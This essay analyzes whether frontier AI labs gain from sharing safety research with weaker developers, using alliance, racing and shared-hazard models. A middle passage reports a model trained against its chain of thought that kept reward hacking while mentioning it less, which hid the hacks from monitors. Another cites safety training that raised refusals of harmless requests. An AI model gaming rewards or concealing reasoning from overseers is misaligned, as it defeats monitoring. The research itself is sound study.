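In the last row, a direct link to a weak firm is worth 0.5 to a strong firm, which is less than the staff time it takes to support. The weak firm would accept the link, because one strong partner would also connect it to all the others. With five firms of each type, total value would be higher if a single strong firm linked to every weak one. No strong firm will do this, because it would supply all the staff time while most of the benefit went to other firms. So strong firms can exclude weak ones even without market rivalry, if supporting a partner takes enough staff time.

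### Firms that move together or look ahead

Pairwise stability considers changes to only one link at a time, and this limit matters even more when firms are unequal than when they are equal. In the earlier example with θ = 0.3 and φ = 3.52, a strong firm that cuts one weak partner raises its profit by 2.3%. If both strong firms drop both weak firms together, each strong firm's profit rises from 416 to 556, a gain of 34%. The weak firms are then linked only to each other, and each one's profit falls from 420 to 284.

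The two strong firms gain from a joint break even when the gap is small, as long as θ is below about 0.95, or 0.93 when research is very expensive. By this test, full sharing is stable only among near equals, whereas under pairwise stability it remains stable down to a θ of about 0.49.

The split may not last. At θ = 0.8, the joint break raises each strong firm's profit from 427 to 475, but either one could then earn 507 by taking back one weak partner. This would cut the other strong firm's profit to 415, less than it earned when everyone shared. Each strong firm has this incentive for any θ between 0.62 and 0.95. Below 0.62, neither wants a weak partner back, so the split holds without any promise between them.

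Zirulia describes a similar cycle among four firms with different specialities. After three of them jointly cut off the fourth, in many cases one of the three gains by linking with it again, which leads back toward full sharing. Zirulia suggests this may help explain why real alliances are often unstable.

Foresight can stop such a cycle. Mauleon, Sempere-Monerris and Vannetelbosch (2018), in *R&D Network Formation with Myopic and Farsighted Firms*, compare myopic firms, which look only at the immediate effect of a change, with farsighted firms, which consider where it will lead. All firms start out equal, and each link benefits everyone connected to the two partners, directly or through others. For eight firms, profit rises with the index

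9 × (the size of the firm's own group) − (the sum of the squares of all group sizes)

A single group of eight gives each firm an index of 8. If the firms split into groups of six and two, each member of the larger group has an index of 14.

A myopic member of the group of six would cut off a partner at the edge of the group, because the remaining five would then have an index of 15. But the rejected firm would join the other two, and the index for the five would fall to 11. A farsighted firm foresees this and keeps the link. Mauleon and colleagues find that firms form two groups of nearly equal size when all of them are myopic, but that one group contains about three quarters of the firms when most are farsighted. They note that Francis Bloch found the same proportions in 1995, using a model in which firms form whole groups instead of links.

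Mauleon and colleagues find that a few participants that accept every link, as long as they do not make a loss, can prevent the split and keep all the firms connected in one network. They have public bodies and universities in mind for this role.

The firms in this model start out equally productive and still end up in two separate groups, so an industry can split in two without a productivity gap. Better evidence for the explanation by Heydari and colleagues would be that the stronger firms are in one group and the weaker ones in the other, and that the stronger firms turned down links the weaker ones wanted.

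## What effort, productivity and sharing mean in AI safety research

A split by productivity among AI developers would support the model only if their research works like the research in the model. There, research makes a product cheaper to produce, firms pass it to partners they have chosen, and each partner can use all of it at once. AI safety research often works differently. Some of the differences make a frontier lab more willing to share, and others make it less willing.

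### Publication instead of private links

A firm in the model chooses each partner it shares research with and gets that partner's research in return. But when a lab posts a finding on its website, every rival can read it without having to share any research of its own.

Google did this in October 2026 with a finding about reasoning models, which write out their steps before they answer. Developers read that text to catch reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning.

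The run was small and played no part in any production model. During training, the model's mentions of hacking fell by 61%, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks it didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start to about 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. So the penalty taught the model to mention its hacks less, but the model kept hacking. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report, gives these figures. Cheng (2026) copied the passage to the public forum LessWrong, in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, four days after Google's announcement.

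A rival can act on this without any code from Google. It only has to avoid grading the reasoning during its own training.

The earlier formula for very expensive research also covers one-way sharing, so it can put a price on publication. Suppose two strong firms share privately with each other, and two weak firms with θ = 0.3 do the same. One of the strong firms then considers sharing more widely:

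| What the strong firm does | Change in what research adds to its profit |
|---|---|
| Links privately to one weak firm | −13% |
| Links privately to both weak firms | −18% |
| Publishes everything | −32% |

The last two rows differ by the value of what the weak firms would have sent back. The amount lost by publishing doesn't depend on θ, because the strong firm receives nothing from the weak ones however good they are. It would also cut its research to a third of the earlier level, since all its competitors would benefit.

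Under this model, a frontier lab should read what others publish and publish nothing itself. Labs do publish, so either they have reasons the model leaves out, such as the danger that a rival's accident poses to them, or they lose very little by sharing some findings. The second explanation fits Google's finding fairly well, since a warning about a training mistake does little to make a rival's AI cheaper or better.

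A lab that publishes its research can also get useful work back from the research community as a whole. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a commitment in Amazon's safety framework to publish its findings at safety conferences and borrow from academic work presented there, though Amazon could borrow that work without publishing.

### Findings that overlap

In the model, a firm can use a research result without leaving less of it for others, and this is also true of safety findings. But adding partners' research together, as the model does, is a mistake because two firms sometimes discover the same thing.

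Like Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have accidentally graded their models' written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), during training. OpenAI built a system to detect the mistake and found it in the training of several recent models, according to *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* by the safety research group Redwood Research. At Anthropic, the mistake affected about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and was at least the second such incident there, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*.

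Three labs that tell each other about this mistake don't learn three times as much as one. The later reports still have some value because the results differ. Google measured a clear effect in its small run, while OpenAI found no clear damage in its released models. Comparing the runs could help show how much of this pressure makes a model start hiding things.

Overlap in findings does the most harm to links between unequal developers. As noted earlier, with four firms and fixed effort, a firm gains from cutting a link when it receives less than a quarter as much research as it gives. Suppose a frontier lab has 100 findings and a smaller developer has 40. If none overlap, the lab receives 40 and gives 100, so it keeps the link. If the lab already knows 30 of the 40, it receives 10 and gives 70, so it gains from cutting the link. Two labs with 100 findings each, 80 of them in common, would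 exchange 20 for 20, which is less than they would exchange without overlap but still balanced.

A smaller developer that works through the same list of problems as a frontier lab, but with fewer people, will mostly find what the lab already knows. A team with an unusual method may overlap little with the lab's work, in which case it is closer to a firm with a rare speciality in Zirulia's model.

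Because their research overlaps, labs could also save money by agreeing in advance who studies what. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists avoiding redundant work among the benefits of exchanging alignment methods and evaluation metrics. No work is redundant in the additive model, so it understates this benefit. A frontier lab gains from dividing the work only if it trusts the smaller developer to do its part well.

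### What a weaker developer can use

Cohen and Levinthal (1990) argue in *Absorptive Capacity* that a firm's ability to use outside research depends mainly on what it already knows, and that firms build this ability partly by doing their own research. A firm that invests too little early on may find it hard to catch up later.

They also warn against relying on one well-informed employee to bring in outside ideas, because the rest of the group needs enough background to understand them. A small AI developer with a single safety researcher is in this position. The researcher may fully understand a new method, but the engineers who run the training also have to know what to change.

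Leahy and Neary (2007), in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, build this idea into a model of cost-reducing research. One version, which they take from Kamien and Zang, is

usable research = (1 − δ) × x^δ × X^(1 − δ)

where x is the firm's own research, X is its rivals' research, and δ measures how hard that research is to absorb. With δ = 0 the firm can use everything, as in the model of Heydari and colleagues.

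Take a weak firm that does a tenth as much research as a strong one. With δ = 0.25 it can use 42% of the strong firm's research, and with δ = 0.5 only 16%. The strong firm can use all of the weak firm's research. (The formula gives it more than 100%, a fault that Leahy and Neary point out for firms that far outspend their rivals.)

For every unit the strong firm receives, the weak firm can use 10 units if absorption is effortless, 4.2 if δ = 0.25 and 1.6 if δ = 0.5. Under the rule for four firms, the strong firm cuts the link in the first two cases, though the second is close, and keeps it in the third. A weak partner's poor absorption therefore makes the frontier lab more willing to share, but it also makes sharing less useful.

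Leahy and Neary find that when it takes work to absorb other firms' research, a firm has an extra reason to do its own, because doing research helps it use what others have found. A smaller developer that receives a frontier lab's results might therefore do more safety research than the basic model predicts, and have more to offer in return.

The smaller developer could also be the one that refuses. *Research Joint Ventures Cartelization with Asymmetric R&D Spillovers* (Atallah, 2005) shows that a firm prefers separate research to a joint venture with full sharing when little of its own research leaks to its rival but much of the rival's leaks to it. Such a firm already learns a lot without an agreement, so full sharing would mainly help the rival. A small team that keeps a clever method secret while reading everything a frontier lab publishes may be in this position. In the model of Heydari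 and colleagues, nothing leaks without a link, so a less productive firm always wants a link to the most productive one.

Some safety methods need much more computing power than others. *EOPSA* (2026) describes safety training that uses a model's own outputs and optimizes only about 9 to 12 tokens, or pieces of text, per example, so a small developer probably has enough computing power to use it. The method in *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) adds reflections on safety to the text used in pretraining, the first stage of training and the one that takes the most computing power. A developer with a finished model would have to repeat much of that stage to adopt the method. Felstead suggests that labs could pool computing power for safety work, partly to support smaller ones.

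### Whether results transfer between large and small models

A developer may understand a method and have the computing power to use it, yet get worse results on its own model. Probes, a common safety tool, are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity and flag signs of harmful content. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports tests on 20 models from five families, with between 32 and a million labeled examples per model. The lowest error a probe could reach fell with model size, following a power law. More examples brought a probe closer to that minimum but not below it, so a developer with a smaller model gets a less accurate probe from the same method.

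Other methods also help larger models more. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes a patch for models that have lost some of their safety training. With the same settings, the patch raised safety scores by an average of 1.3 percentage points on versions of an 8-billion-parameter model and 5.6 points on versions of a 27-billion-parameter model. But the two groups came from different model families, which may matter as much as size. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a new training order cut harmful responses by 35.3 points on one 8-billion-parameter model and by only 6.6 points on another of the same size.

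Some safety methods can help small models too. The pretraining method in *Beyond Safe Data* gave the lowest rate of successful attacks at every size tested, from 135 million to 4 billion parameters. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) describes strengthening a model's safety by adjusting it along an internal direction associated with refusing harmful requests. A 14-billion-parameter model became safer with the direction taken from a related 32-billion-parameter model than with its own. But this transfer works only if both models' internal representations have the same number of dimensions.

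Even a successful transfer leaves work for the recipient. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) finds that, in four model families, probes trained on a base model stayed about as accurate on later versions of that model, but the threshold for raising an alarm had to be reset for each new dataset.

A weaker developer can offer more if its findings on small models transfer to large ones. *Position* (2025) argues that frontier labs should have to release small versions of their models for outside research. It describes experiments in which researchers learned a correction on a small model and translated it for a larger one. Across seven kinds of behavior, including refusal and flattery, the translated correction usually came within 5 to 10% of one made on the larger model. If this holds for the strongest models, a developer without a frontier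 model can still produce safety research that a frontier lab wants.

Safety results from small models may not hold for larger ones. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) finds no consistent relation between model size and safety, and in most open model families the larger models are more vulnerable to attack. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that some safety measures get worse with size, or get worse and then better, which makes predictions from small models unreliable. Many of the studies it covers stop at 70 billion parameters. A frontier lab would therefore have to repeat a smaller developer's experiment on its own models before relying on the result, which makes the exchange less valuable but still worth something.

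### Safety research that improves the product

The cost-reduction model fits best when safety research also makes a product better or cheaper. Work on reward hacking is a good example, because a coding model that cheats on its tests also produces code that customers can't use. Another example is LASER, a method OpenAI describes on its public alignment research blog. It uses simple classifiers to pick out the conversations most worth examining in a safety evaluation, which makes evaluation cheaper for OpenAI and for any rival that adopts it.

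Other safety work does nothing for most customers. In *EOPSA*, safety training raised a 14-billion-parameter model's average score on four safety tests from 80% to 99% and left its reasoning almost unchanged. But the model also refused 6.6% of harmless requests, up from 1.6%. The training protects people whom the model might otherwise have helped someone harm, but it gives some paying users a slightly worse product. With *Safety Direction Adapter*, the 27-billion-parameter models lost 2.5 points of general ability.

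The model can account for this difference with a parameter d, the fraction of each unit of research that lowers production costs. Adding d is equivalent to changing the research cost coefficient from φ to φ/d². When d = 0.5, the coefficient quadruples, and in the earlier four-firm example the strong firm's gain from cutting off a partner with θ = 0.3 falls from 2.3% of its profit to about 0.5%. The threshold for θ hardly changes, because d applies equally to the research the strong firm gives and the research it receives.

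When d is zero, sharing doesn't hurt the frontier lab in the market, but it doesn't benefit the lab either. The lab would then not share if doing so took even a day of staff time, unless it had some other reason to want its rivals' models to be safe.

The value of d can also differ between the research a lab shares and the research it receives. A frontier lab could share tests for dangerous biological knowledge, which do little for a rival's sales, and receive a cheaper way to catch coding errors. This suggests that frontier labs would share research on extreme risks more freely than research on reliability. The line between the two isn't always clear, because scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability, as *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* notes.

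### Measuring the productivity gap

Relative productivity, θ, compares how much research each firm gets for the same money. It does not directly measure whose model is best. A lab can lead in capability and still have an ordinary safety programme, and the accidents with graded reasoning show that leading labs make basic mistakes.

In the four-firm example with φ = 3.52, full sharing breaks down when θ falls below about 0.49. In safety work, a θ of 0.49 would mean that the frontier lab gets about twice as much useful research as the weaker developer from the same budget. A lead of several months in model capability is not evidence of such a gap.

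If research results could be counted, θ would be easy to calculate. A firm's results are θe and its spending is φe², so

θ = (its results relative to the leader's) / √(its spending relative to the leader's)

A developer that produces a fifth of the leader's results on a tenth of the leader's budget has θ = 0.63. If it needs a fifth of the budget, θ is 0.45. In the second case, the developer gets as much per dollar as the leader but still counts as far less productive, because in the model the first units of research are the cheapest. This may be wrong for safety work, where a team might need expensive models and equipment before it can find anything.

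Staff and computing power measure spending, but labs don't report either for safety work in a comparable way. Both would probably exaggerate the gap in θ between frontier labs and smaller developers. In the model, firms with larger sales do more research, so frontier labs would have larger safety teams even if θ were 1 for every developer.

Publications measure only the results that labs choose to release. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compares the generative AI research of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with that of six leading American universities, from 2020 to March 2025. The companies had an outsized influence overall, and their dominance by total citations was even greater in safety and reliability research. The comparison shows that large developers produce a lot of influential safety research, but it doesn't compare them with smaller developers.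 Citations also favor well-known labs, and a lab that becomes more secretive will look less productive than it is.

Automated research could change θ fastest. If AI systems halve a frontier lab's research costs and nobody else's, every other developer's θ falls by 29%. A developer with a θ of 0.6 would drop to 0.42, below the threshold, even though its own research is no worse. But smaller developers can also rent publicly available models to do research, so the frontier lab's advantage depends on how much better its unreleased models are.

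Google's safety report for Gemini 4 Argon found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research in October 2026. Parts of the work were becoming automated, with people still involved. On that evidence, automation had not yet given Google a large lead in research productivity, although the finding covers AI research in general and only one lab's model.

None of these measures gives a value of θ for safety research in 2026. The leading labs very likely spend much more on it than smaller developers do, but it is unknown whether they also get twice as much for the same money.

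### How each assumption affects the incentive to share

| Assumption in the model | AI safety research | Frontier lab's incentive to share with a weaker developer |
|---|---|---|
| Firms share through private, two-way links | Labs publish many findings to everyone | Lower for publication, since the lab gets nothing back and cannot choose who benefits |
| Partners' research adds up | Different labs often find the same thing | Lower if the developer repeats the lab's work, higher if the two can divide the work |
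| Partners can use everything they receive | Using a result takes skilled staff and sometimes a lot of computing power | Higher, because the rival gains less |
| Results work equally well for every firm | Some methods work less well on small models, and results from small models need retesting on large ones | Higher for what the lab gives, lower for what it gets |
| All research lowers production costs | Some safety work improves the product, and some makes it slightly worse | Little market loss from sharing work that does not improve the product, but little market gain either |
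| θ is known | Nobody has measured it for safety research, and automation may change it quickly | Unclear, and lower if automation helps only the frontier lab |

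## When a rival's accident also harms the frontier lab

The alliance model leaves out accidents. Its firms care about a partner's research only for its effect on costs and sales, so a strong firm has no reason to mind if a weak one sells something dangerous. AI developers may have a reason to mind, because after a serious accident at one of them, customers could lose trust in every developer's models and governments could restrict them all. A catastrophe would harm the frontier lab along with everyone else. These shared risks can make it worthwhile for the lab to share safety research even with a partner that has nothing to offer in return.

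### How much safer the rival has to become

Let δ stand for the amount by which sharing lowers the partner's yearly accident probability, and L for what such an accident would cost the frontier lab. The lab gains from sharing if

δL > the yearly profit it gives up by sharing

This condition extends the model of Heydari and colleagues and is not a result from their paper. It is based only on average outcomes, so a lab that especially fears large losses would share more readily than the condition implies.

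In the four-firm example, a strong firm gives up 2.3% of its profit by keeping its link to a weak firm with θ = 0.3. If an accident at the weak firm would cost the strong firm one year's profit, sharing pays once it cuts the yearly probability of an accident by more than 2.3 percentage points. If the weak firm has only a 2% chance of an accident each year, even eliminating that risk would not make sharing pay.

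The table gives the cut needed, in percentage points a year, for other values of L and of the research cost φ.

| Cost of an accident to the lab | φ = 1 | φ = 3.52 | φ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of a year's profit | Impossible | 23 | 7 |
| One year's profit | 11.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Five years' profit | 2.3 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Twenty years' profit | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

The last row shows roughly the loss of the whole company, if investors value it at 20 times its yearly profit. A lab that worries about losing everything would share its research even if that made a rival only slightly safer, but a lab that expects only some bad publicity would almost never share for this reason.

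Nobody has measured δ, but a scenario in Gan (2026), *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, gives some idea of how large it could be. In it, a single lab moves computing power from customers to safety research, most heavily in the early months. This cuts the probability of catastrophe over the whole period of rapid AI progress from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%, depending on the starting risk. These figures rest on assumed risks and describe a large increase in a lab's own safety effort. But if a shared method reduced a rival's risk by even a tenth as much, the cut would be 1.1 to 2.4 percentage points, far more than the last row requires.

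L can also be negative. If an accident ruins the weak firm and harms nobody else, its customers go to the remaining firms. In the four-firm example, the strong firm's yearly profit would rise 59%, from 416 to 662. The risk of an accident therefore gives the lab a reason to share only if the accident would hurt its own business more than losing a competitor would help it.

When L is positive, the shared hazard lowers the productivity a partner needs. With φ = 3.52, the equations give these thresholds:

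| Value to the lab of the risk avoided (δL), as a share of its yearly profit | Lowest θ it accepts in a partner |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 |
| 1% | 0.42 |
| 2% | 0.33 |
| 3% | 0.21 |
| More than 3.7% | Any |

So a modest concern about accidents is enough to keep the complete network together, as long as the strong firms act separately. If they drop both weak firms together, each strong firm gains 34%, and the extra accident risk would have to cost it more than 34% of a year's profit to outweigh that gain. If an accident costs ten years' profit, the weak firms' yearly accident probabilities would have to rise by a total of more than 3.4 percentage points.

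All these figures are for research that improves the partner's product as well as its safety. Research that adds less to the partner's sales costs the lab less to share, so a smaller cut in accident risk is enough to justify sharing it.

### Whether a wider gap strengthens the incentive

A developer far behind the frontier may have few safety staff and a high accident rate, so sharing safety methods with it could prevent more accidents. But it may lack the skills to use those methods, and its weaker models can do less damage.

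Suppose shared methods halve a rival's accident risk. A rival close to the frontier has a 2% chance each year of an accident that would cost the lab five years' profit, so sharing is worth 5% of a year's profit to the lab. A distant rival has a 6% chance, but its accident would cost the lab only a tenth of a year's profit, so sharing is worth 0.3%, which does not cover a market loss of 2.3%. On these numbers, the shared hazard adds most to the lab's incentive when the rival is already capable, and the lab would accept many such rivals as partners even without that hazard.

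The frontier lab has the most to lose from a rival's accident, but this adds less to its incentive to share than its size suggests. A lab with ten times the profit loses ten times as much money from the same fall in demand for AI, but it also loses ten times as much when 2.3% of its profit goes to a competitor, so size cancels out of the condition for sharing. Size does help with fixed costs, such as the salaries of the people who explain a method to the partner.

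A rival's behavior may depend on how far behind it is. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states that compete to deploy a powerful technology first. Each state can deploy the strongest version it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait and learn more. A disaster harms both states. The state that is behind takes the risk of deploying its strongest version only if losing would be very bad for it and its inferior technology still has a fair chance of winning. It gives up if it is too far behind, and it can compete with a safer version if it catches up. The most dangerous rival is therefore one that is behind but still capable, and δ could be largest for it.

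There is weak experimental evidence that players who fall behind take more risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports a study in which 338 people played a race in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps but added to their own risk of a setback. Players who were behind tended to choose unsafe development more often. However, this finding came from an exploratory analysis after the preregistered hypotheses had failed, and in the full statistical model the effect of position was significant only when the model included each player's first choice. The tendency to take more risks after an opponent had done so was more robust. Each player bore only their own risk, so the experiment did not test whether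 a leader would pay to make a laggard safer.

### Why the largest developer might pay for everyone's safety

If an accident anywhere harms every developer, safety is a shared good, and each developer benefits from it whether or not they helped provide it. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that the largest member of a group tends to carry most of the burden of providing such a good, because it has the largest stake.

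Suppose an accident would cost every developer one year's profit, and a new method costs $50 million and cuts the yearly accident probability by one percentage point. A lab with a yearly profit of $10 billion gains $100 million on average, so it pays the full cost itself. A developer with a profit of $500 million gains $5 million and contributes nothing. The lab still provides too little safety for the group, because it ignores the smaller firm's benefit. If the method cost $103 million, the lab would refuse to buy it, even though it is worth $105 million to the two of them together.

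Olson's argument works best with a single dominant firm. When several frontier labs are similar in size, each can wait for another to act. Once one lab has taught a weak developer how to catch a dangerous fault, a second lab's similar method removes little further risk, so its δ is small.

Tsoy (2026) models a related problem in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, in which one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms. The provider's safety training protects all the firms, while each firm's own safety training protects only that firm. Accidents raise costs for the firm using the model, and the provider benefits from preventing them only through the fees it can charge.

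With flat subscription fees, the provider receives a share of the benefit equal to its bargaining power. If that share is one half, and a firm's protection grows with the square root of the provider's safety data, the provider chooses only a quarter of the data that would maximize the industry's total profit. This holds as long as the firms also do some safety training of their own. With enough customers, the provider may invest so much that the firms do no safety training themselves, which resembles Olson's pattern.

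The customers, by contrast, tend to invest more than would maximize the industry's profit, because a safer firm takes sales from its rivals. With four firms and moderately similar products (γ = 0.5 in Tsoy's notation), a firm that alone cuts its accident costs gains twice as much as it would if all four made the same cut. A firm that gave its safety method to all its rivals would therefore lose half the benefit. So when accidents harm only the firm responsible, competition encourages investment in safety but discourages sharing. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, the ones most likely to harm other developers.

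### Models of racing under a shared hazard

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) asks how fast labs would develop AI if a catastrophe at any one of them would destroy them all. Three labs develop AI from the point when it can automate machine-learning engineering to the point when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for making models more capable, while the share for safety research stays at 5%. Finishing earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize.

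| | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They choose separately, but speed wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets the best speed for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| The common rule can delay the finish by 12 months at most | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

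The gap between racing and the common rule comes from what makes a lab accept one more month of delay. Delay gives safety research more time, which lowers cumulative hazard, the total risk built up over the period. Under a common rule, a month is worth waiting if it lowers that hazard by 0.25 percentage points, enough to make up for receiving the profits later. A racing lab requires

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

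where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start helps, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, this comes to 8.3 points. Of this, 0.25 is the cost of waiting and 0.5 arises because a lab's own speed adds only a third of the total hazard. The other 7.5 comes from the prize.

These numbers describe an assumed scenario, not a forecast. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set κ so that racing labs would spend 50% of their computing power on capability research. If racing carries a 25% risk instead, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%. Racing is still much more dangerous, but the difference shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

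Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* that two firms can sometimes slow down without a common rule. In their model, safety advances at a fixed speed g, measured as a fraction of the fastest speed at which a firm can develop AI. When the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate a, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate b.

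If the hazard is a constant h whenever capability is ahead of safety, then:

- when h is below (1 − g)(a − b), the firms race, and no lasting restraint is possible if each reacts only to current conditions;
- when h is between (1 − g)(a − b) and (1 − g)a, racing and restraint are both stable;
- when h is above (1 − g)a, restraint is stable and permanent racing is not.

With a = 2, b = 1 and g = 0.5, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. If safety progress speeds up to g = 0.75, they fall to 0.25 and 0.5. At a hazard of 0.4, firms could only race before but can now hold back, and at 0.6 permanent racing is no longer stable. Faster safety progress encourages restraint here because firms that keep pace with safety give up less growth.

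In Gan's baseline, each lab contributes to the hazard, and a lab benefits equally from a given reduction in hazard whether it happens at that lab or at a rival. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the hazard depends only on the more capable firm, so the leader gains nothing when the follower's system becomes safer. A frontier lab's reason to help a weak developer therefore depends on whether that developer's models can cause a disaster before they reach the frontier.

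Neither paper models the sharing of safety research. Both study speed and treat safety research or safety progress as fixed in advance. Gan finds that labs would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their capability findings at once, because none could then get ahead. That result applies to capability findings, and publishing safety methods would not remove the race for the prize. Tsoy studies investment by a provider and its customers, not sharing between rival AI developers.

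### When the leader shares in return for restraint

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) comes closer to the question, although its preliminary model concerns states and the sharing of AI technology in general. In the model, one state is ahead of the other, and research by either may cause a failure that harms both. The leader offers to share some of its tested discoveries, including ways to operate them safely, if the laggard stops its own research. If either side breaks the agreement, the race resumes.

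The leader gains because it is sure to reach the most powerful technology first, and because the laggard no longer causes failures. The laggard receives new technology without paying for research. In one example, the agreement works when the laggard is two discoveries behind. If the laggard is only one behind, it prefers to race. If it is three or more behind, the leader keeps its discoveries to itself because the laggard poses little threat.

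If failures are harmful enough, that upper limit disappears, and the leader shares however wide the gap is, just to prevent accidents. This is the clearest formal support for the idea that a shared hazard can keep a strong party sharing with a weak one. But the hazard falls mainly because the laggard stops developing, and a company is unlikely to give up its own research for access to a competitor's older work.

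### When the recipient uses safer methods to move faster

The break-even condition assumes that a partner with better safety methods has fewer accidents. The partner might instead build a more powerful system and accept the same risk as before. Economists call this risk compensation, and it can reduce δ to zero.

Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains a model of this problem by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe. At a developer's current level of knowledge, a higher-performing system is also riskier. A safety breakthrough makes a system of any given performance safer, but it also lets a developer raise performance at the same level of risk as before. Competition can push developers to raise performance until the whole safety gain is gone.

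Sharing lowers risk if the recipient is already near its performance limit, because it has little room to push further. So safety methods may help most when they go to developers that were paying little attention to safety. Developers that were holding back have more room to speed up, and for them only a large safety improvement is sure to help. Total risk can also rise in the model, but Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice because it requires two restrictive assumptions.

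A formula from *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) helps to show how quickly a gain can disappear. In simplified notation,

safety = A × (spending on safety)^s × (performance)^(−t)

where A measures how effective safety work is, s is the return to spending on it, and t is how strongly higher performance reduces safety. Suppose a shared method raises A by 20% and spending on safety stays the same. When t = 1, a 20% increase in performance cancels the benefit. When t = 2, an increase of about 10% is enough, and when t = 0.5 it takes 44%. Even before that point, the frontier lab may be worse off, because an accident with a more powerful system could do more damage and L would rise.

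In the model of Stafford and colleagues, a safety improvement can raise the overall risk of disaster. When the states care only moderately about losing, they both deploy their most powerful versions of the technology if each attempt carries less than about a 17% chance of disaster. Above about 20%, they hold back and at most deploy a weaker version until one state has mastered the technology. An improvement that cuts the risk of an attempt from 21% to 16% therefore leads them to stop holding back, which makes a disaster more likely overall. Below 17%, further improvements reduce the overall risk because the states are already deploying their most powerful versions. The jump in overall risk is this sharp partly because the states have only a few versions to choose from.

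The same model implies that bitter rivals should sometimes get safety methods sooner, because they are willing to deploy dangerous technology anyway and making it safer helps at once. Stafford and colleagues suggest holding back small safety improvements from rivals that would otherwise wait to deploy, until the research has made the technology much safer. They also suggest working on the safety of less powerful versions, so that states choose those instead. This second approach also benefits a frontier lab because it gives a competitor less help with its strongest products.

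How much the recipient speeds up depends partly on how much it can gain by going faster. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. Information about risk can also speed up a rival. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) gives conditions under which voluntary warnings increase the risk of an accident.

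In one case from Gan, faster racing cancels only part of the benefit of more productive safety research. If the same safety research produces 25% more knowledge, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 63% at the old speed. But the labs then raise the share of computing power they devote to capability research from 50% to 61%, which brings the probability back up to 66%. Across the improvements that Gan tests, faster racing cancels 26% to 34% of the gain. If a partner's faster racing cancelled 30%, the cut needed in the four-firm example, measured before the partner speeds up, would rise from 2.3 to 3.3 percentage points.

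The payoff formula in Gan's paper can also estimate how sharing safety research affects the lab that shares it, although the paper does not use it that way. Suppose one lab gives a single rival the method that produces 25% more safety knowledge, and the rival speeds up just as the labs did in that test. The rival finishes about a month sooner, and the first lab's chance of winning the prize falls from 33.3% to 32.4%. But the chance that all three labs avoid a catastrophe rises from 25% to about 27.7%. Sharing therefore raises the first lab's expected payoff by 9%, even though it makes a competitor faster.

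That result depends on a very high starting risk and on the labs being equal. It also concerns a better way of learning about safety, with benefits that grow over time, rather than a single finding. Fudenberg and Koh likewise find that faster continuing progress on safety encourages restraint, whereas in the model of Stafford and colleagues a single improvement can be enough to make rivals deploy. A frontier lab worried about risk compensation therefore has a reason to share results steadily and to stop if the recipient uses them to race. But it can't stop sharing a method it has already published, and it can tell when to stop only if it can see how fast the recipient is moving.

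## What a safety disclosure reveals to a competitor

A lab's safety publications can also help rivals judge how fast it is moving. A lab that announces its new model can break into secure computers also reveals that it has built such a model. Haotian Ding's November 2026 paper, *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a lab that finds a danger and decides whether to warn the people who could guard against it. In the model, the warning contains no research a rival could use, but advanced labs still have more reason than others to keep quiet.

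### The lab's choice and the rival's response

The lab tests an unreleased model and sometimes finds externally verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. It also knows whether it is "advanced", meaning that its research has passed a major milestone. The rival knows neither the test result nor whether the lab is advanced. Dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a warning also suggests that the lab is advanced.

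A warning brings the lab a benefit b, mainly because defenders can then patch software or restrict access, which makes an accident less likely. Preparing the warning takes an amount of effort m, such as checking the evidence and removing details that would help attackers. This effort varies from case to case and is equally likely to be any value between 0 and C.

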